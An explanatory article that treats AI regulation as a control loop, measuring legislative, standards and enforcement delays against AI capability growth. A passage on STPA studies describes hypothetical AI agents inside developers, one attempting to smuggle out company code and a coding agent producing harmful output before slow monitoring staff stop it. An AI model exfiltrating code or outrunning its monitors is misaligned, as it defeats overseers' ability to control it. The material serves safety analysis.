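# Control latency in AI regulation: when rules take longer to change than AI does

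## What does it mean to treat regulation as a control loop?

Control latency in AI regulation is the time between a change in artificial intelligence (AI) and when a regulator's response to that change takes effect. The term comes from control engineering, which deals with keeping a process within limits, such as the temperature of a furnace or the distance between two aircraft. Engineers have long studied delay because a controller that acts on old information can fail even when every part of it works. Like a controller, a legislature or agency observes a process, decides, acts and waits for the result. Lawyers, economists and technology scholars have described the problems that arise when the process changes faster than the response, mostly under names that predate the current generation of AI. With the engineering terms, we can specify which steps cause the delay and how much delay is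 too much.

### The parts of a loop

In a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head, a change at the tap takes several seconds to reach the bather. The water is cold, so the bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change because the pipe is still full of cold water, and turns it further. Several seconds later the effect of both turns arrives at once and the water scalds. The bather wrenches the tap back, but must again wait several seconds for the correction to arrive.

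The bather is the *controller* and the flow of water is the *controlled process*. Turning the tap is a *control action*, and the feel of the water is *feedback*. The bather also has a *process model*, a belief about how hot the water is and what a given turn of the tap will do. The error is in this model, because the bather judges the tap's current setting by water that left it several seconds ago. Someone who knew how long the water takes to arrive would turn the tap once and wait.

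In AI regulation, the controller is a legislature, an agency or a court, and usually several at once. The controlled process is the development, release and use of AI systems. Control actions include rules, orders, fines and refusals of approval. Feedback reaches officials through incident reports, test results, inspections, hearings, lobbying and the press. The process model is what officials believe about what current systems can do, who is building them and how companies will react to a rule. Part of this model is written into law, because a statute's definitions and thresholds preserve its drafters' understanding of the technology.

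The control-loop model fits AI regulation only loosely in places. A bather has one goal and a reliable thermometer, whereas governments disagree about what AI regulation is for, and there is no agreed measure of the state of AI. Companies, unlike water, also prepare for a rule before it applies, lobby against it and look for ways around it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) emphasises that regulated firms learn and reorganise, often in ways that move a risk elsewhere without removing it. A loop model can include these reactions in the process being controlled, but they make that process much harder to predict than water in a pipe.

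### Accidents as inadequate control

Safety engineers included legislatures in control loops well before anyone proposed regulating large AI models. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson (2004), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Most earlier models explained an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Leveson objected that some accidents involve no failed part.

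One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that, after any fault, the computer should leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and started to increase the cooling water. The computer held the water at its low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere, even though every component had met its specification.

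STAMP therefore treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, in which the system of controllers did not enforce a limit on behaviour that was necessary for safety. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out its current state. She arranges the controllers in a hierarchy, with Congress and the state legislatures at the top, followed by agencies, industry associations, insurers and courts, then company management, then engineers and operators, with the physical process at the bottom. Controllers pass constraints down the hierarchy and receive reports from below, and each step takes time. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current practice.

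STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method that engineers use to look for such failures in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the control structure. They then take each control action in turn and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios that could bring the unsafe action about. The handbook sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds and calls the list provably complete. Its running example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the same categories carry over to a regulator:

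| Unsafe control action | Aircraft brakes | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The brakes do not engage on landing | No authority restricts a dangerous model |
| Given where it causes a hazard | The brakes engage during a normal takeoff | A disclosure rule puts details useful to attackers in public view |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The brakes engage too long after touchdown | An order to withhold a model comes after the developer has published it for download |
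| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed | A monitoring duty expires while the system is still in wide use |

Timing is a separate category because the right action can still come too late. In the handbook's example, braking is the right action on a runway, but the time limit reads "TBD seconds" because engineers can't set it without knowing the aircraft's speed and the length of the runway. Whether an action is late depends on the deadline set by the process being controlled. A response that takes a year might be prompt for a building code and useless for a model that anyone can already download.

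Late actions and wrong actions also need different fixes. A regulator that passes a harmful rule needs better judgment, since passing the rule sooner would only bring the harm forward. If a rule is sound but late, drafting it more carefully may make things worse by adding to the delay. In practice the two problems overlap, because a long delay can turn a right action into a wrong one. The bather's second turn of the tap would have been correct if the water had still been cold at the source. Leveson allows for this when she notes that a process model may be only temporarily wrong, because of time lags in the loop.

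Several recent papers apply STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and late action is a recurring problem in them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might smuggle out the company's code. One of the four unsafe actions he followed up was a security team's delay in shutting the agent down after an attempt. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct a generic developer and found a similar case, in which oversight staff stop a coding agent only after it has produced harmful output. They say this could happen because the organisation's decision procedure uses up the available time after staff see the need to act, or because the warning sits in a queue before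 it reaches them. They also flag a 30-minute monitoring delay that should be checked against the agent's working speed.

Both routes have plain counterparts in government, but the evidence is limited. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and offer their scenarios as candidates for a developer to check, and the controllers in their analysis are a company's own staff. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, traced how each part of a simple control loop can fail when the system contains AI. They left systems with no single controller, which include much of AI regulation, for later work. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) come closest to public administration in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They mapped the controls around a Dutch city's welfare-eligibility software with eight participants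 from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society. The exercise identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed by itself, including citizens' inability to contest wrongful decisions.

### When one part changes and the others do not

Adequate control often becomes inadequate through what Leveson calls *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes to other parts. She credits the idea to Leplat, who studied industrial accidents and wrote about it in 1987. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial reference software from Ariane 4 despite flying a different trajectory, and it was lost on its first flight. The original safety analysis for pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie still in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. That assumption no longer held once doctors began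 to implant pacemakers in children.

Controls that were well designed at the outset can stop suiting a process because the process has changed. Carlucci and colleagues describe this happening inside an AI company when a developer upgrades its coding agent. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring thresholds are still the ones staff tuned to the previous model. In law, Tekla Emborg notes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act covered systems with specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI.

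Asynchronous evolution appears in two places in Leveson's classification of control flaws. The controller's procedure may fall behind the process it controls, or its understanding of that process may become outdated. An agency with excellent information but no power to amend its rules has the first problem. An agency that could amend its rules overnight but learns of new capabilities a year late has the second, and faster rulemaking would not help it much.

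### Where the delay sits

Delays also differ in how the effect arrives over time. A *pure delay*, which engineers call dead time, is an interval in which nothing happens, followed by the full effect. If the delay is τ, the effect at time t comes from what the controller did at time t − τ. With a *gradual lag*, the effect begins at once and builds up. In the simplest case, the share of the full effect present after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time constant of the process. This is 63% after one time constant, 86% after two and 95% after three.

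The shower has both pure delay and lag. Hot water takes time to travel down the pipe, which is a pure delay, and the cold metal of the pipe then warms up gradually, which is a lag. A statute that applies from a fixed future date resembles the travel time, and the slow spread of compliance afterwards resembles the warming. (Companies that prepare early for a known date convert some of the pure delay into lag.) Lag is easier to manage because the bather can stop turning the tap at the first trace of warmth. During a pure delay, the controller has no such feedback and must rely on the process model alone.

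Leveson adds delay in feedback, which arises when sensors report only at intervals. The controller then has to predict when an earlier action will have taken effect, or it may repeat the action needlessly. When actions are slow to work, the controller instead has to predict a need before it arises.

Economists divide the time differently. In their work on monetary and fiscal policy, the *inside lag* runs from when a problem arises to when the authorities act, and the *outside lag* runs from the action to its effect on the economy. A central bank can change interest rates at a single meeting and then wait many months for the full effect, so most of its delay is outside lag. A legislature may argue over a tax cut for a year, but the money then reaches households fairly quickly. For an AI rule, faster voting shortens only the inside lag, which covers noticing, deliberating, drafting and voting,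 and not the outside lag, which covers transition periods, guidance, compliance and enforcement.

Liu (2026) makes a similar division in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots that run on general AI models. Observational lag is the time before the effects of deployment become reliably visible, institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches affected workers and regions. Liu's test for an institutional response is usefully strict, since a new enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or the delivery of funded support ends the lag, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not. Liu also warns that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most of them go unreported, in which case a short measured delay is misleading.

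### Older statements of the worry

The best-known early statement of this problem is David Collingridge's, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes its central sentence, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, Collingridge continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In control-loop terms, feedback improves as a technology spreads, but the same control action has less effect. Even a regulator that could act instantly would face this *Collingridge dilemma*, because the evidence comes late. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, and he favoured arrangements that can adjust as evidence comes in.

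The *pacing problem* is more directly about speed. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that waves of technical change were arriving faster than regulators could deal with them, a theme Lyria Bennett Moses and others had written about before. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pacing problem as compounding Collingridge's dilemma, because policymakers must act under uncertainty and through slow institutions. Careful drafting only partly protects against this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the drafters of the United States Copyright Act of 1976 aimed for technology-neutral language, but home video recorders and digital streaming still produced disputes they had not foreseen. It describes lawmakers as choosing between acting without enough facts and not acting at all.

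The pacing problem is usually stated only as law changing more slowly than technology. Emborg lists two ways to address it, which are to speed up oversight or to slow the development or deployment of the technology. In control terms, the first shortens the delay and the second slows the process. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who compare the interval between changes in AI capability with the time institutions need to respond in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that a response slower than the change does not by itself prove failure. Existing safeguards may have enough margin to cover the difference.

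The margin a regulator needs depends on how far the process moves before the regulator's response takes effect. Suppose the quantity of concern grows exponentially and the loop delay is two years. If the quantity doubles every ten years, it will be about 15% larger when the response takes effect than when the regulator observed it. If it doubles every year, it will be four times as large, and if it doubles every six months, sixteen times as large. Control theory also gives conditions under which delay makes it impossible to hold a growing process steady. Those conditions, too, depend on the length of the delay relative to the speed of the process, a comparison that the older formulations leave out.

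## How long does a regulator take to act?

Hardly anyone records both the start and the end of a regulator's loop delay. Official histories tend to start with a published proposal, after officials have already spent months or years noticing a problem and deciding to act on it. They tend to stop on the day a rule takes legal effect, which may be well before any enforcement. The whole delay is easier to estimate when split into seven stages: noticing, deciding, drafting, adopting, writing technical standards, compliance and enforcement. The EU AI Act provides dates for most of them.

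### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. The proposal still did not define general-purpose AI.

The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its text already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament added its own duties for such models in June 2023. According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators still disagreed about whether to include the most capable models in the final weeks of talks that December. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not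 Fix the European Union’s AI Act* that language models broke the law's original design, which tied duties to the sector in which a system operated. ChatGPT could be used across sectors, so lawmakers had to add a second layer of duties based on capabilities.

The slow procedure was useful here because lawmakers could still change the text when ChatGPT appeared. An Act adopted in mid-2022 would have needed an amendment. A long drafting stage does less harm if the drafters keep taking in new information.

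The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but its duties start on different dates. The EU changed some of those dates in 2026 when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the number of months from the original proposal to the start of each duty. The dates for the bans and for general-purpose models come from the law firm CMS (2026). The revised dates come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the 2030 date comes from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

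| Duty | Original date | Current date | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 45 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 51 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 67 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
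| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |
| Certain high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 | unchanged | 111 |

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Duties for general-purpose models took 51 months from the proposal, 32 from the release of ChatGPT, and about 62 from the release of GPT-3. No single figure is the correct one, because each measures something different. The first measures the time taken by the legislative process, the second the response to a public shock, and the third the response to evidence that specialists already had.

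The Omnibus became law much faster than the Act it amended. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. Besides postponing duties, it banned AI "nudification" systems, which make intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission's proposal but seven and a half years after an app called DeepNude offered the same service in June 2019. Most of those seven and a half years passed before EU lawmakers drafted the ban.

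### Waiting for technical standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are general. For example, a provider must manage risks and keep its system adequately secure, but the Act doesn't specify which tests or records are enough. *Harmonised standards* are meant to supply that detail. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one may presume that it meets the matching legal requirement.

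*Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the two bodies to the member states, gives their timeline. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. When that deadline arrived, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. The Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. By September 2025 the bodies projected their first deliveries for the second half of 2026. They explained that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

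CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft standard out for public comment, called the Enquiry, and then to a formal vote. In October 2025, to save time, they decided that a draft that passes the Enquiry can skip the vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the Enquiry are held for the next version of the standard, which somewhat lowers the quality of the first version because it is published with known objections unanswered.

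The first of these standards to arrive covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, 38 months after the original request. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. That was ten weeks after companies were originally supposed to comply.

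The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with the late arrival of national authorities and of the bodies that assess conformity. The first standard came a little over 14 months after the April 2025 deadline, and the Omnibus postponed the stand-alone high-risk duties by 16 months. The delay in the standards therefore led to a delay of about the same length in the duties. Companies have about 17 months between the first standard and the duties, compared with about 15 under the original schedule. They will have less time for standards that are still unfinished. The postponement may also have been a retreat from rules that went too far, but late standards alone could explain its length.

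For general-purpose models, independent experts worked with the Commission to write a voluntary code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025. The code came out ten weeks late but still three weeks before the duties began, and their start date was not postponed. The same law therefore got its technical detail in under ten months for these duties and in more than three years for those on high-risk products. The code was faster partly because it was less ambitious. Companies may decline to sign it, so it needed less agreement than a standard for every high-risk product in Europe.

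Standards also take a long time to change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication, and it reviews each one at least every five years. ISO published its standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. If the responsible committee waited for the five-year review and then spent three years on a revision, the 2023 text would stay unchanged until about 2031. Committees can start a revision earlier, and they have good reason to in a fast-moving field.

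The greater danger is that a law copies a standard and then keeps the old version. For example, a 1970 statute let the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopt existing industry standards during its first two years without the usual procedure. Hundreds of OSHA's current requirements rest on about 200 of those standards. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new equipment and machinery.

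### China, California and Colorado

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May and issued the final Interim Measures in July. They took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft and eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT. During that time, the EU institutions were still negotiating a proposal that was already two years old.

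The Chinese agency could move this quickly because it did not need a new statute. It acted with six other government bodies under existing laws on cybersecurity and data protection, and it could build on rules for synthetic media that had taken effect in January 2023. The four-month procedure still left time to revise the draft. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts systems not offered to the public. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the comments influenced these changes, and this speed depends on the agency facing few legal challenges.

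California took longer, although neither of its two bills moved slowly. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and reshaped it around transparency after the experts reported in June. It requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

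California took just under 23 months to get from the first bill to a law in effect. SB 53 alone took less than 12. The veto added a year, but the state spent part of that year gathering evidence and produced a law that the governor would sign. Whether that year was lost depends on one's view of SB 1047. Its supporters would say that the state's response is still incomplete because the stronger safeguards were never enacted.

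Colorado had the opposite experience: it adopted its law quickly but was slow to put it into effect. Its AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated decision systems, became law in May 2024. By March 2026, legislators had postponed its provisions until at least June 2026 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). American states do not generally struggle to pass AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 bills in 2025, of which almost 150 passed. In Colorado, as in the EU, most of the delay after the vote was the wait for the duties to apply.

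### How long American agencies take

The cases so far are single laws, and one could pick others that were faster or slower. Rules made by American agencies offer larger samples. Congress often passes a statute and leaves the details to an agency, which normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then publishes a final one.

The first wait is between the passage of a statute and the agency's proposed rule. A study of the Department of the Interior, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), found that the median wait was just over a year when Congress gave a narrow instruction and many years when it gave a broad one. Some waits lasted decades. Agencies acted much sooner when a statute expressly directed them to issue a rule.

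GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 significant rules that four agencies completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. Rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over one year, while those at the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven, and one FDA rule on drug labelling took nearly 14. GAO warns that the sample is too small to represent all rules, and it relied on officials' best estimates of when work began. In most cases the agency spent at least as long preparing the proposal as on all the later steps.

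GAO's auditors examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. About 54 of those months came before the proposal and 39 came after it. The slowest standard, on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. The fastest, a 1989 update of exposure limits for hazardous substances, took 15 months, and a court later struck it down in full. These averages exclude standards that OSHA had not finished. For example, OSHA had been working on a silica dust standard since 1997 when the auditors reported in 2012, and it did not complete the standard until 2016.

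Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main explanations: procedural requirements that had accumulated since 1980, shifting priorities within the agency, and unusually strict review by the courts. OSHA has to show, industry by industry, that each standard is feasible, which means visiting workplaces whose owners may refuse entry. Getting a single industry survey approved and carrying it out can add a year or more. Deadlines seem to shorten the process. Nine standards for which Congress or a court had set time frames took an average of 55 months, against roughly 100 for the others. The comparison overstates the effect, though, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

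Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has a broader estimate. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the group found an economically significant rule, roughly one with effects of $100 million a year or more, takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on an agency's agenda. Such rules take almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

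### The dispute over "ossification"

Many administrative lawyers believe that American rulemaking has *ossified*. They think courts, presidents and Congress have placed so many demands on agencies that rules now take far too long, and agencies avoid making them. Thomas McGarity set out the standard version of this argument in 1992. The evidence for it was mostly case studies of troubled rules until Jason and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin tested it on large datasets.

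In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. In their model, procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages.

For their second test, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee went back to before the supposed change. They collected 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990 and measured the time from proposal to final rule. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year. From 1976, it finished only about 65% within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90%. Rules did slow down, but only 17 of them took five years or more, and the department completed 89% of its proposals in the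 first period and 88% in the second. The Yackees also found that the department's park service had begun to explain its rules better, so some of the extra time was useful. The park service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because it now answered public comments.

Richard Pierce, one of the scholars whose view the Yackees were testing, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012). He first objects that the Yackees started measuring too late. Courts expect a proposal to be close to its final form, so agencies do much of the work before they publish it. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. His main objection is that the Yackees misunderstood the thesis. It concerns controversial rules with high stakes, not the uncontroversial majority, which nobody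 claims are slow. Pierce roughly equates these high-stakes rules with the hundred or so economically significant rules each year.

Pierce is right about the clock but goes too far in estimating that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. That estimate applies the EPA's ratio to rules that took a full two years after proposal, and most of the Interior rules took less than one. With OSHA's ratio, a rule that took a year after proposal would have taken about two and a half years in total. The objection about uncontroversial rules is weaker against the Yackees' earlier study, which left out routine rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). But non-routine rules are a much wider category than economically significant ones, and Pierce concedes that nobody had yet studied a large sample of the latter.

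Both sides can be right about the rules they have in mind. Calling rulemaking "ossified" implies both that it is slow and that added procedure has made it slower. The second claim is doubtful even at OSHA, where the average time to issue a rule rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91. Only the first claim matters for loop delay, and how slow rulemaking is depends mostly on the type of rule. A first federal rule on frontier AI would be new, costly and certain to end up in court, so OSHA and the EPA are the better guides. A routine update to an existing rule could be more like the typical rule at Interior, which took months once the department had published its proposal.

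### The two ends of the loop

Before anyone drafts a rule, officials have to learn that something has changed, and much of their evidence reaches them only when a report is published. The International AI Safety Report, for example, is a research review written for governments by about 100 experts. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Two shorter "key updates" came out in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. Officials who relied on the report alone would still have waited more than eight months for the first update, and the studies it reviews also take time to carry out.

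Enforcement can be quick when a suitable law already exists. On 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service, made changes and restored it within a month. The authority used the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018, so it could skip the drafting and adopting stages. Its investigation took far longer. It announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024, nearly 21 months after the emergency order, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

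### Which stages can overlap

Some stages can overlap. Officials can gather evidence throughout, and companies can prepare for a duty while lawmakers are still debating it. Overlap saves time only if the earlier stage ends roughly where people expected. The Commission asked for standards 14 months before the EU published the finished Act, so the standards committees began work on requirements that were still under negotiation, and the Commission later had to replace its request.

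Other steps have to happen in sequence. An American agency must normally publish a proposal and consider the comments before it can issue a final rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a harmonised standard only after CEN and CENELEC have published it, and that companies gain the legal presumption only after the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. Project engineers call the longest chain of such steps the *critical path*. Saving time anywhere else does not bring the end date forward. A regulator that wants to act sooner therefore has to find the stage that is delaying the others. In the EU, that stage was the work of two private standards bodies outside the legislature's direct control.

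The table gives a shorter and a longer documented case for each stage. Adding up either column would not give the total time a regulator takes, because the cases come from different legal systems and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Shorter case | Longer case | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Over 8 months from the first International AI Safety Report to its first update | 12 months between full editions | Nothing; it can continue throughout |
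| Deciding | 3 months from the veto of SB 1047 to the introduction of SB 53 | Many years from a broad statute to a proposed Interior rule, drafting included | Some evidence of a problem |
| Drafting | 3 months before the proposal for one Securities and Exchange Commission rule | 54 months before the proposal, on average, at OSHA | A decision to act |
| Adopting | 3 months from draft to final text for China's generative AI measures | 39 months from proposal to entry into force for the EU AI Act | A published draft |
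| Technical standards | Under 10 months for the EU code of practice on general-purpose models | 41 months from request to legal effect for the first harmonised standard | Can start early, but needs the final legal text to finish |
| Compliance | 1 month from final text to effect in China | 48 months from entry into force for high-risk AI inside products in the EU | Preparation can start early; the duty needs an adopted law |
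| Enforcement | 4 months from the release of ChatGPT to Italy's emergency order, under an existing law | Nearly 21 months from that order to a fine | A duty already in effect |

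## How fast does the regulated thing change?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Whether that was slow depends on how much AI changed in the meantime, and the answer differs by measure: what the best models can do, what a given ability costs, how often companies release new models, how widely people use them, or how much harm they cause. A regulator that tracks the wrong measure may rush a rule that could have waited, or spend years on one that people needed within weeks.

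### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of capability growth is the *time horizon*, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

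METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and would need longer than an employee who knows the code.

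In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table compares the doubling times from the two task sets, with confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Tasks since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
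| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. The choice of tasks explains much of this change. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5's was 55% higher, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

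On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. The European Parliament settled its position on general-purpose models in June 2023, and the duties began in August 2025. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of task that the best models could handle grew about 60-fold.

Small errors in the doubling time matter a great deal over delays this long. After two years, a horizon that doubles every 161 days is 23 times as long, while one that doubles every 107 days is 113 times as long. METR's interval for models since 2023 includes both. (The growth rate p, which is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, is about 1.9 a year for a doubling time of 131 days. It also helps to determine how much delay a controller can tolerate.)

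### Measuring the newest models

METR has too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she judged this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five. But the confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had only 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

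With so few hard tasks left, the results also depend more on how analysts model the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published an update in November with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them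 useful.

The speed of growth is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

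A steady doubling time also does not necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

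If regulators misjudge the horizon, they will also misjudge their deadline. Suppose they want a safeguard in place before models can carry out a particular dangerous task. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, misjudging the horizon by a factor of 2.3 moves the deadline by about five months.

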